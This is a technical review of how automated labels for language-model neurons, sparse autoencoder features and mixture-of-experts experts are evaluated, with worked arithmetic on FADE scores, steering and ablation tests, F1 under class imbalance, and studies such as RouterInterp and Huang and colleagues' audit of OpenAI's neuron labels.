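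This rule is lenient. Suppose the model receives the label "musical instruments" for feature 4127 and writes one sentence each about a violin (activation 8), a guitar (4), a trumpet (0), a drum (0) and a flute (0). The average activation is 2.4, compared with 0 for five unrelated sentences, so the label passes although three of the five sentences did not activate the feature. The share that did, 2/5, is more informative because it estimates the label's precision.

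*Semantic Regexes* points out that generated text works well for finding labels that are too broad, but not for finding ones that are too narrow. To discover that the label "violins" leaves out guitars, a researcher still needs natural passages on which the feature is active.

The pass rule also favours neurons over sparse autoencoder features. A feature that is inactive on all ten sentences fails, since zero is not higher than zero. A neuron nearly always has a nonzero activation, so a useless label passes about half the time. Labels written from activating examples passed for 86% of neurons in one Llama model and 56% of features in an autoencoder for a related model, but this gap doesn't show that the neurons had better labels.

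### The four measures in FADE

Each of the four scores in FADE, the framework by Puri and colleagues, catches a different kind of bad label.

| Measure | What FADE compares | Bad label that it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Activations on text written from the label and on ordinary text | Too broad or vague to produce activating text |
| Responsiveness | Activations on natural passages that do and don't express the concept | Unrelated to what activates the unit |
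| Purity | The same passages, ranked by activation | Leaves out other things that activate the unit |
| Faithfulness | Output with the unit at different strengths and at zero | Doesn't describe the unit's effect on output |

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula,

|2A − 1|

where A is the area under the ROC curve. Taking the absolute value gives credit to labels for neurons that respond to a concept with unusually low activations. For a sparse feature that ordinary text almost never activates, the clarity formula has a simple meaning. If a share q of the generated passages activates the feature, those passages beat ordinary text and the rest tie with it. A is then q + (1 − q)/2, and clarity equals q. "Musical instruments" would score 0.4 on the five sentences above. Ties have to count half, because the formula as published counts only wins and would give a score of 1 to a feature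 that never activates.

One feature in the study is active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural passages used in the test rarely mentioned belts in any other sense. Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts mostly writes about clothing.

Another example is feature 9295 in Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The feature is active on random strings such as "eklovlfjkeos". Its published label on Neuronpedia describes JavaScript code, perhaps because code often contains strings that look random, but ordinary JavaScript written from that label would contain few such strings. Puri and colleagues' pipeline produced a better label, which describes nonsensical or random alphanumeric strings.

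Their pipeline failed on feature 3286, which is active on line breaks. Neuronpedia's label was about function definitions, and theirs was about mathematical expressions and numbers. They had split their corpus into sentences, which removed the line breaks, so the explainer was given only unrelated text. They prepared the test corpus the same way, so the natural-text measures could not have confirmed the right label either.

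FADE also found problems that simulation had missed. Choi and colleagues had labelled one Llama neuron as active on names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna", with a simulation score of 0.77. The label scored well on clarity and responsiveness, but its purity was close to zero because the neuron also responds to some uses of "is" and to some code patterns. In a wider sample from the same project, the top 10% of labels by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than average, and worse purity.

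To measure faithfulness, the subject model continues 50 random passages for 30 tokens each, with the unit at several strengths. A language model then rates whether the continuations express the concept. The score is

max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

where R₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept when the unit is set to zero, and R_max is the highest share at any strength. If the shares are 4% and 28%, faithfulness is 0.24/0.96, or 0.25.

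The faithfulness formula keeps the best of seven settings, so some of the score can be luck. If a concept appears in 10% of continuations regardless of what the unit does, chance gives a faithfulness of about 0.06. Labels averaged about 0.01 for Gemma 2 neurons and 0.17 for Gemma Scope features, but the comparison is uneven because FADE multiplies a neuron's current activation, which may be close to zero, while it scales a feature from the highest activation in the corpus.

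Puri and colleagues ran the faithfulness test only when clarity and responsiveness were both at least 0.5. This saves compute, but it skips units whose labels describe their effects well but their inputs badly.

### When the feature is at fault

A correct label can fail on generated text if the feature itself is unreliable. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests for this without using the label. A language model reads 15 excerpts that activate a feature and writes ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. Of 1,347 features with high label scores, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less.

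In a blinded check, people compared real activating examples with 62 of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature. They rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for real activating text. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" stays inactive on algebra because a more specific feature is active instead. The 6% may not apply to all features, because the study excluded about four-fifths of the features it sampled for being too rare or for failing to activate on shortened versions of their own examples.

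Testing texts written from the examples as well as texts written from the label helps to show whether the label is at fault. If nine of ten texts written from the examples activate a feature but only four of ten written from the label do, the label is probably too broad. If only four of ten activate it in both tests, a better label may not help.

### Testing vision labels on generated images

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, used generated inputs to check labels for neurons in image classifiers. They first selected neurons that responded much more strongly to some images than to most. For each neuron, they took the 20 images that activated it most, cropped them to the active regions and grouped similar crops. A vision-language model then picked the best-matching concepts for each group from a fixed list.

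An image generator draws pictures of a concept to verify that the neuron responds to it. The activation rate is the share of these pictures on which the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold that only 1% of the original images reach. For neuron 162 in a ResNet-18 model, both concepts came from strongly activating images, but "Small Round Beards" had an activation rate of 0.26 and "Curly Dense Coat" had a rate of 0.98.

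The test clearly favours the curly coat, but 0.26 is still far above the 1% rate for the original images. Perhaps some of the generated beards were curly, or the neuron responds to generated pictures of animals in general. Images of an unrelated concept would provide a baseline, as a shuffled label does.

The method's average activation rate on a larger model was 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Some of this lead comes from the calculation, because Ji and colleagues discard every concept with a below-average rate and compute the 86% only from the rest. Discarding doubtful labels is useful, but it raises the average without improving any label. For example, if four concepts have rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, discarding the lower two raises the average from 0.5 to 0.7. Without the verification step, the method scored 73%.

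Scores were 75% for a model trained on satellite images and 84% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated pictures differed from real satellite images in perspective and texture, so a correct concept could fail the test because of how the generator rendered it. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses both generated images and 50,000 real ones that were not used to write the labels, which makes such failures easier to notice.

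The test that Ji and colleagues call an intervention changes the input rather than the neuron, so it can't show how the classifier uses the neuron. To test that separately, they disabled a neuron that responds to cats' eyes, and accuracy fell mainly on cats and related animals.

### Amplifying and suppressing a unit

To steer a language model with a feature, researchers add the feature's direction to a layer's vector:

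h′ = h + α × m × d

Here h is the original vector, d is the direction, m is the feature's highest activation in a corpus and α sets the steering strength. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses α = 2 and α = −2 and generates 72 texts per feature. Ablation instead sets a feature's activation to zero. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation gives evidence of whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour on the tested inputs, while steering gives evidence of whether it is sufficient in a particular context.

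A feature that responds to a concept may do little to produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of a token from the list.

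Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third had higher output scores. One early feature was active on "primary", but amplifying it had no useful effect before the text collapsed into "school school school". A later feature had an input score of zero, yet moderate amplification produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

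Choosing features by output score raised the average steering score on an existing benchmark from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their results with the benchmark's earlier figures for autoencoders, which their method already exceeded without selecting features by output score.

### Labels based on effects

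If steering is the goal, it makes sense to write the label from the unit's effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three sources of evidence by having GPT-4o mini write a label from each. The first was the usual set of activating examples. The second, vocabulary projection, lists the tokens that the feature's direction most promotes or suppresses according to the model's output weights. The third, token change, amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

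The team tested the labels on inputs with the ten-sentence test and on outputs by steering. In the steering test, the subject model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four steering strengths, two positive and two negative. A language model judge received the label and three sets of continuations, one from steering the labelled feature and two from steering random features, and had to pick the set that came from the labelled feature. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

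The table shows the pass rates for autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small, with margins of error of two to three percentage points.

| Evidence for the label | Llama, inputs | Llama, outputs | GPT-2, inputs | GPT-2, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| Vocabulary projection | 20% | 48% | 24% | 43% |
| Token change | 25% | 53% | 25% | 43% |
| All three, in one label | 63% | 52% | 60% | 47% |
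| All three, as separate labels joined together | 39% | 56% | 42% | 47% |

Labels from activating examples were much better on inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that labels based on effects were generally better on outputs, often by a wide margin, but in these two autoencoders the advantage was small or absent. FADE found similarly that, for Gemma Scope, labels made from promoted tokens had higher faithfulness than three other kinds of label (0.29 compared with 0.21) but the lowest clarity.

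Combining the evidence in one label gave the best results on inputs and a small gain on outputs. Some of the gain on inputs may come from the label's length, because a longer label gives the sentence writer more to include and a single activating sentence is often enough to pass.

The output scores overstate how often the judge recognises a feature, because some correct answers are guesses. If the judge recognises a share k of the features and guesses on the rest, its success rate is k + (1 − k)/3. The best result in the table, 56%, therefore means it recognised only about a third of them. The test is also fairly easy because the other two sets come from random features. Taking these sets from features with related effects would show whether the label is specific enough.

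The two kinds of evidence can complement each other. One feature is active on text about business and competition, and amplifying it promotes words about war, which together suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Among 100 features whose labels passed both tests, the input and output labels were similar for 41%. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

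Labels based on effects can also suggest inputs that activate features that appear to be dead, meaning never active on a corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used such labels and the tokens the features promote to activate 62% of the apparently dead features they tried in one type of autoencoder and 9% in another. Most of the successful prompts were just a start token and one other token, so they are evidence that a feature can activate but little evidence of when it does so in ordinary text.

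### The intervention score

Paulo and colleagues score a label by asking how much easier it is to guess after reading steered text. For a label z, the intervention score is the average of

log P(z | steered text) − log P(z | normal text)

where P is the probability that a language model gives to the label as a description of what the text contains in an unusual amount. If "reputation" has a probability of 2% after a steered passage and 0.5% after a normal one, the difference is log 4, or about 1.4.

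One intervention test uses 40 passages that activate the feature, each cut off at the first active token. The explainer writes a label from the tokens whose probabilities rise most under steering in ten of these passages. For scoring, the subject model continues each of the other 30 for up to eight tokens, with and without steering.

A very strong intervention can make any feature easy to label, because the model repeats a few tokens. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at the same intervention strength, which they measure as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention. The divergence is zero when the intervention doesn't change the probabilities. Trained features scored higher than random directions, and correct labels scored higher than shuffled ones.

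Features with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One feature made the model write about reputation, although no simple description of its inputs worked well. This suggests that some features are easier to describe by what they do than by when they are active. The comparison used different labels for the two scores, so it doesn't show that a label that describes a feature's inputs well tends to describe its effects on output badly.

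### Mistakes that the generator shares

A test on generated text is weaker if the generator misunderstands the label in the same way as the explainer. Puri and colleagues warn that when a feature responds to a concept only in English, a language model may give it a label that covers every language. If a feature that responds only to English greetings is labelled "greetings", a generator asked for greetings will probably write most of them in English, and the label will pass.

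Using a different model to generate the text helps only if that model tends to write different kinds of text. It is more reliable to ask explicitly for variety, including other languages, rare examples and near misses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' prompt instead asked for literal examples that used the label's own words, and for neutral sentences that were completely unrelated.

### Unnatural states and missing effects

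Steering can also create behaviour that never occurs in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes hidden pathways, parts of a model that are inactive on natural inputs but become active when an intervention pushes the model into an unusual state. An effect that depends on such a pathway doesn't show what the unit normally does.

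FADE sets a feature to as much as 50 times its highest observed activation and doesn't check whether the output is still grammatical. A model that wrote "hair hair hair" in every continuation could therefore get a perfect faithfulness score for the label "hair". Gur-Arieh and colleagues used weaker interventions because stronger ones produced similar repetition.

Researchers can check whether a steering effect comes from general disruption by comparing steered activations with natural ones. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the interventions changed the length of a layer's vector by no more than about 10%, similar to the natural variation between inputs. Interventions at the next token position disturbed the activations by a similar amount but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption was unlikely to explain the main result.

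A survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), calls tests of causal effects the most rigorous way to evaluate labels. They are the right tests for claims about effects, which simulation can miss, as Paulo and Belrose (2026) note in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. But a label can correctly describe a unit's inputs without predicting its effects. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents chose features for concepts such as Portuguese. Many of the features separated relevant text from other text, but few steered the model reliably. The Portuguese features that four of the agents chose had no measurable effect on any of six prompts.

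A null result may also come from the test, since the intervention may be too weak or other features may compensate for it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), steering a small model in the wrong direction had exactly zero effect because the model's output function cut off negative values. FADE can miss units that suppress a concept, since a concept that is already rare can't become much rarer. Steering in both directions and starting from prompts where the concept is already common make such effects easier to detect.

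## Labelling the experts of mixture-of-experts models

The tests described so far suit units that have one activation value per token and are inactive on most text. But an expert outputs a vector and handles a large share of tokens. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model often used in this research, has 64 experts in each layer and uses eight of them for each token, so an average expert handles one token in eight. Most sparse autoencoder features are active on fewer than one token in a thousand.

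Whole passages are poor test items for detection. If the router chose experts independently for each token, an average OLMoE expert would handle at least one token in 98.6% of 32-token passages (1 − 0.875³²), so the answer to whether the expert is active anywhere in a passage would nearly always be yes. Researchers instead mark the tokens that the expert handled and ask whether those tokens fit the label.

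### Measuring an expert's impact

Since selection by the router is only a weak sign of activity, Herbst and colleagues rank an expert's tokens by impact, the router's weight times the length of the expert's output vector:

impact of expert i on token x = g_i(x) × ‖E_i(x)‖

An expert with a weight of 0.5 and an output of length 0.2 has an impact of 0.1. Another expert with a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 4 has an impact of 0.4, although the router gave it less weight. A passage's score is the highest impact on any of its tokens.

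A layer adds up its experts' weighted outputs, so an expert's impact equals the distance the layer's output would move if that expert contributed nothing. But this movement may not change the model's prediction. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, measured the same distance and checked whether experts with a larger average impact had more effect on the model's output scores. In Qwen1.5-MoE, experts with a larger average impact tended to have more effect at every tested layer from layer 6 onwards, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.39. In OLMoE, the relationship became stronger only at the last layer. High-impact passages from earlier OLMoE layers may therefore not reliably show how the expert affects the model's predictions.

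### Two methods and their scores

Herbst and colleagues labelled all the experts in 14 layers of three models. They ran the models on two million tokens of mixed text in 32-token passages and kept the 40 passages with the highest impact for each expert. The explainer read 20 of these, along with lists of the tokens the expert's output most promoted, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. The scorer judged ten of the other 20 passages and ten passages on which other experts in the layer were active. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. Scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses the smallest share of its experts per token, often exceeded 0.9.

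Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out to explain why the router selects an expert. They used sparse autoencoder features to divide an expert's work into groups. For each token, they calculated the expert's margin,

m_i = h_i − τ_i

where h_i is the router's score for expert i. If the router selects k experts, τ_i is the kth highest score among the other experts, so the router selects expert i when the margin is positive. They estimated how much each feature raises the margin and kept the 45 features whose support was most specific to tokens that the expert handled. For each feature, the explainer saw passages in which the feature was active and the router selected the expert, and others in which the feature was active but the router did not. It then wrote a description covering every distinct pattern it found.

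The table compares the two tests.

| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of label | 3 to 12 words | As long as the patterns require |
| Active items | 10 high-impact passages | 15 passages with at least one token sent to the expert |
| Inactive items | 10 passages from other experts | 85 passages in which the router never selects the expert |
| Scorer's rule | Accept if the marked tokens fit the label | Rate the match from 0 to 4 and accept 2 or more |
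| F1 | Above 0.8 for most experts | 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, 0.60 on OLMoE |

Lasy and colleagues also ran their own version of the Herbst method through their test. It averaged 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, whereas the method usually scores above 0.8 on OLMoE in Herbst's paper.

### How class balance changes F1

Part of the gap is arithmetic. If a scorer answers "active" to every item, its recall is 1 and its precision is the share of items that are active, π. Its F1 score is then

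F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Answering "active" every time scores 0.67 in the Herbst test, where half the items are active, and 0.26 in the RouterInterp test, where 15% are. A score of 0.31 is therefore only slightly better than this baseline in the RouterInterp test, but would be far worse than it in the Herbst test.

A useful label also scores lower when active items are rarer. The table shows F1 for a scorer that is equally accurate on active and inactive items.

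| Scorer | 10 active, 10 inactive | 15 active, 85 inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "active" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Right on 80% of each kind | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Right on 90% of each kind | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Scores from an uneven split can also be converted to an even one. On gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp's labels had an average precision of 0.47 and an average recall of 0.64. With 15 active and 85 inactive items, these figures imply that the scorer wrongly accepted about 13% of the inactive items. With equal numbers of active and inactive items, the same error rates would give an F1 score of about 0.72.

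Lasy and colleagues chose 15% because it is close to the share of tokens that an average expert handles. Their items are passages, however, and a much larger share of passages contains at least one such token, so 15% is below the natural rate for these items. It is still a reasonable way to make the test stricter.

### Different passages and a stricter scorer

Class balance doesn't explain the whole gap, since a label that scored 0.80 on an even split would be expected to score about 0.55 with 15% active items, well above 0.31. The choice of active passages probably matters too. For example, the label "closing brackets in LaTeX" might fit all of an expert's high-impact tokens but only 4% of all the tokens the expert handles. The label would then fit all ten active passages in the Herbst test. In the RouterInterp test, a passage with four marked tokens would have only about a 15% chance (1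 − 0.96⁴) of containing one that fits. Recall would fall from 1 to 0.15 because the RouterInterp test covers all the tokens the expert handles.

The scorers also follow different rules. Under the Herbst prompt, the scorer should accept marked tokens that fit the label and reject those that clearly violate it or are unrelated. Under the RouterInterp prompt, the scorer should treat false positives as serious errors and give only 1 out of 4 for a match in wording or broad topic. With the RouterInterp prompt, 19% of the OLMoE labels from the Herbst method scored exactly zero because they were too narrow.

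Comparing the methods within one test removes these differences, and RouterInterp scored highest at every tested layer. But the test favors RouterInterp's labels. It measures how well a label predicts the router's choices, which RouterInterp was designed to explain, and the test's prompt tells the scorer that a label may join many unrelated patterns with "OR". Longer labels also have more chances to match. Increasing the number of features from 25 to 45 lengthened the descriptions by about 90 tokens and raised the score by about 0.03.

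The features seem to help. The same explainer scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b when given ordinary passages from each expert, not grouped by feature. A simple lookup that predicted "active" whenever a marked token was among the 100 that most often went to the expert scored 0.30 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.34 on OLMoE, where it beat the Herbst labels.

The RouterInterp test matches the number of marks in active and inactive passages, which removes the counting cue described earlier, but it places the marks in inactive passages at random. If an expert tends to handle several tokens in a row, unbroken runs of marks could still reveal which passages are active. Scoring with shuffled labels would show whether the scorer benefits from this cue.

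To check the scorer, Lasy and colleagues had two people do the same task blind on each of 150 passages covering 25 experts. The people agreed with each other 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49, and with the language model 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.60. The difference could be due to chance, so the model appears to apply labels about as consistently as a person does. The modest kappa between people shows that whether a token fits one of these labels is often a matter of opinion.

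### Tracing an expert's contribution

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether an expert affects the output as its label implies, which neither F1 score measures. They picked ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had a language model write 20 short texts from each label. Each text has a trigger word, on which the expert should be active, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

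They then calculated how much each expert in the layer contributed directly to the target's score. In most cases, the labelled expert was the top contributor or among the top eight. On texts written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time.

The top-eight result is weaker than it sounds, because OLMoE selects only eight experts per token and the others contribute nothing. Any selected expert with a positive contribution is therefore in the top eight. The 80% is also close to chance, since an average expert goes unselected on 87.5% of tokens. The support for the labels comes from the contrast with texts written from an expert's own label, on which the router consistently selected that expert.

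Although Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, they didn't change the model. The calculation covers only the direct path from an expert to the output and ignores what later layers do with its contribution. This calculation also resembles the evidence behind the labels, because the explainer had already seen which tokens each expert promoted. The test shows that those patterns extend to new text, but not that removing the expert would change the prediction.

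### Removing families of experts

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) removed experts from Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. They identified the 16 experts that the router favoured most strongly for each of six kinds of text: Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, mathematics, code and general questions. They preregistered these groups of experts before removing any of them.

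A family counted as a module if removing it met two conditions. The damage to its own kind of text had to be more than two standard deviations above the average damage that removing 16 random experts did to that text. The largest damage to any other kind of text had to be at most a third of the damage to its own. The table shows damage as the increase in loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. The stricter rule requires a family to meet these conditions even at the least favourable ends of the confidence intervals.

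| Family | Own text | Bar from random experts | Largest effect on other text | Simple rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 | passes | passes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 | passes by 0.002 | fails |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 | passes | fails |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 | fails by 0.009 | fails |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 | fails | fails |
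| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | fails | fails |

Removing the Arabic family reduced the typical probability of the correct token in Arabic text about sixfold (e^1.80 ≈ 6). Most of the other families also mattered to their own text, but removing them damaged other text too much.

The verdicts depended on the test passages and the metric. The Spanish family looked selective on one set of passages, but in a test on Wikipedia articles, removing it also harmed performance in Arabic. The mathematics family passed the simple rule when Salomone and colleagues measured the probability of correct solutions, but when they measured the share of problems solved, removing the family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and 11 on general questions. Those accuracy tests used only 25 and 80 questions.

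These results count against broad labels such as "the code experts", but they don't show whether narrow ones are accurate. An expert could be accurately labelled as closing brackets and still matter to mathematics, code and legal citations.

The families may also be poorly defined. The paper identifies each expert by a single number out of 128 and describes masking the chosen experts at every layer. If the same numbers were masked throughout, each family mixed unrelated experts, because expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection with expert 30 in the next. That would make clean modules harder to find. As a check, Salomone and colleagues found the expected separation between languages and tasks in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they report it for which experts the router used, not for the effects of removing them.

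### Redundant experts

A label can be accurate even if removing its expert changes very little. In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of the eight active experts, starting with the highest-weighted. In the layers they tested from 0 to 9, removing seven raised the average loss by at most 0.083. In the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.43, mostly because of large effects on a minority of tokens. The remaining computation can evidently make up for most missing experts, so an ablation that has little effect in an early layer is weak evidence against a label.

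Their main experiment tested whether routing statistics predict which experts matter. The four statistics were how often the router selects an expert, its average weight when selected, and the average and spread of its activation size. For each statistic, they removed the highest-ranked active expert at each of 200 tokens per layer, separately removed the lowest-ranked one, and compared the losses. Across three models, five layers and four statistics, none of the 60 comparisons met their standard for a reliable effect. The largest effect size was 0.22 standard deviations.

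Engmann and colleagues argue that the experiment was sensitive enough because ranking experts by their weight on the individual token predicted importance in OLMoE's last layer, with an effect size of 0.23. But they had rejected the 0.22 result because a second statistical test did not confirm it at the corrected threshold. The 0.23 result also missed that threshold, with a p-value of 0.019 against the required 0.01. The experiment therefore gives no reason to trust routing statistics as a measure of importance, but it could have missed small effects.

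### Steering experts and paths

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) provide the strongest causal support for labels on individual experts. They trained models of 76 to 84 million parameters with 1,024 tiny experts in each of eight layers. Each expert reads one direction in the layer's vector and writes one direction back. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and selects the experts closest in direction to each token.

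They labelled experts by the words their output directions promote, such as "before", "after" and "prior" for a temporal expert. Steering the router towards that expert raised the probability of temporal words on 98% of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. Blocking a geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23%, and rewriting its output direction lowered it by 46%. Blocking experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts.

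Blocking random experts had no effect either, but this is a weak control because the router uses so few of the 1,024 experts that a random one was probably inactive. Blocking another active expert would be a better test of whether the effect was specific to the label. Steering also shifts the token's position relative to every expert in the layer, so the 321% may not come from the temporal expert alone.

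These experts are also much easier to label than ordinary ones. Each reads and writes one direction, so it is effectively a neuron with its own router, whereas an OLMoE expert contains 1,024 neurons. Even so, Ternovtsii and Bilak judged only about 15% of their experts to be clear specialists and 65% to be moderately polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things.

In larger models, a meaningful unit may be a path of experts through several layers. Earlier work found such paths easier to interpret than single experts. Building on that work, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, forced tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B onto chosen paths by raising the router's score for one expert per layer. Sending the colon in a line of code along the path for clock times raised the share of digits in the output from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for a random path. A path built from Chinese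 religious words made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random path did, but their total probability was still below 1%, and the generated text hardly changed.

This intervention gave the promoted expert a weight of about 0.96, compared with 0.42 for a typical top-ranked expert. With the weight at 0.42, religious words were still 3.5 times as likely as normal, but the increase on a separate list of words was not statistically clear. The experiment shows that the choice of experts can affect output in a meaningful direction, but not that any one expert on the path has a religious role.

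### One role or several

Herbst and colleagues conclude that most experts perform one narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, whereas Lasy and colleagues conclude that an expert usually has several unrelated roles. Their label for one gpt-oss-20b expert covers words for bruises and other injuries, code and technical notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

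Lasy and colleagues measured this variety by taking the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection and sorting their labels by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's features fell into about 11 clusters on average. They argue that a single coherent domain would give one cluster and random assignment about 16.6. Expecting only one cluster is too strict, because a domain such as medicine could easily span several. Sorting by meaning can also hide a shared operation. An expert that closes brackets in code, equations and citations would appear to have three unrelated subjects.

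Other evidence counts against experts specializing in broad domains, but it doesn't settle how many narrow roles each expert has. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports that OLMoE and two other models use largely the same experts across subject areas, with an average overlap of about 0.87, where 1 means identical sets. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, trace the router's choices to the geometry of the layer's vectors. The router multiplies a token's vector by a fixed matrix, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts. Tokens with very different vectors can also go to the same expert, so an expert could have unrelated roles.

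Herbst and colleagues' measurements fit both views. They divided the vocabulary into groups of related words and scored, from 0 to 1, how much the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. The LaTeX expert scored 0.05 with ten broad groups and 0.35 with 5,000 narrow ones. They interpret this as specialisation in a narrow task. But an expert that promoted words about bees and graphics cards would also score low with broad groups and higher with narrow ones. Narrower groups also tend to increase this kind of score whatever the expert does.

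The required label format partly affects which label an expert receives. The Herbst prompt requires a single hypothesis stating what all the examples have in common, so the label for an expert with four roles must either be vague or omit some of them. One OLMoE expert was active on the "i" of "i.e." in 11 of its 20 passages, and the explainer labelled it as completing common abbreviations. The other passages included "An" before "swers", "j" before "ungle" and the drive letter in file paths. The label had perfect precision but a recall of 0.3. A reader could say that this expert has several roles, or that its one role is to complete a string from its first characters.

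RouterInterp's format favours the answer that an expert has several roles. Its prompt allows the explainer to merge similar patterns or report only one, but the explainer starts with 45 separate groups of passages. So finding several patterns in them is weak evidence that the expert has several roles.

High-impact passages can also make an expert look more specialised than it is. Herbst and colleagues describe one OLMoE expert as predicting the rules and terms of role-playing games, with an F1 score of 0.82, but most of the tokens it processes are common words such as "and" and "of". If its share of tokens is close to the average of one in eight, role-playing games can account for only a small part of the tokens it processes. The label may describe the expert's strongest effects correctly without being informative about the rest.

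A fairer comparison would give one explainer a random sample of an expert's tokens and ask for two labels of equal length, one describing a single role and one listing several. The researcher would test both labels on new random tokens and, separately, on high-impact ones. If the single-role labels did as well as the multi-role labels on random tokens, the case for unrelated roles would be weaker. If they did well only on high-impact tokens, both research teams could be right about different parts of an expert's activity.

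## How often confident labels are wrong

A label can be confident in three ways. It can be worded without hedging, as in "musical instruments". The explainer can state a high probability that the label is right, such as 90%. Or the label can have a high automated score. A label worded without hedging may still have a low score, and hedged wording isn't always a sign of doubt. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's labels, where it broadens the label without suggesting that the label might be wrong.

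### Testing OpenAI's highest-scoring labels

In the first strict test, Huang and colleagues measured confidence by simulation score, using GPT-2 XL neuron labels that scored at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 of these labels, although OpenAI had reported just over 1,000, and sampled 300 at random.

They built two sets of sentences for each label. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each one. The neuron should be active on all of these. For the second, the team searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit the label. If the neuron responds only to the labelled concept, all of these words should fit the label. The team checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the incorrect and ambiguous ones. GPT-3.5 was unreliable on labels about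 spelling, so the team used a short program to judge those.

The average precision was 0.64, so neurons stayed inactive on 36% of the words that fit their labels. The average recall was 0.50, so half of the words that activated a neuron didn't fit its label. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for labels paired with random neurons. Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, and the rest had 0.62.

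Among these 300 labels, a higher simulation score didn't mean a better label. The correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1, with a 95% interval of about −0.21 to 0.01. But all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. A label scoring 0.9 could still be better than one scoring 0.3.

Like the "stop" label, labels with low precision could still get high scores from OpenAI because five random passages almost never include text that would show a label is too broad.

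The test counts any activation above zero, however weak, but this strict rule explains little of the error. When the team fitted a separate cut-off for each neuron, the average F1 score rose only to 0.60.

These figures also don't measure how many labels are wrong. An average precision of 0.64 could mean that every label is correct for 64% of its words, or that 64 labels in 100 are perfect and the other 36 are entirely wrong.

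### Wrong concepts and missing effects

One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for only some mentions of days. The mentions it missed didn't follow the word "on", and it was also active for "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". The explainer had apparently based its label on the days without accounting for the preposition.

Another neuron had a label about small or minor changes but was about as active on words with the opposite meaning, such as "drastic" instead of "negligible". Huang and colleagues examined 100 labels whose neurons were also active on words outside the label, and found antonyms among those words in at least six cases. In most cases, the extra words formed a coherent concept unrelated to the label, as superposition would predict.

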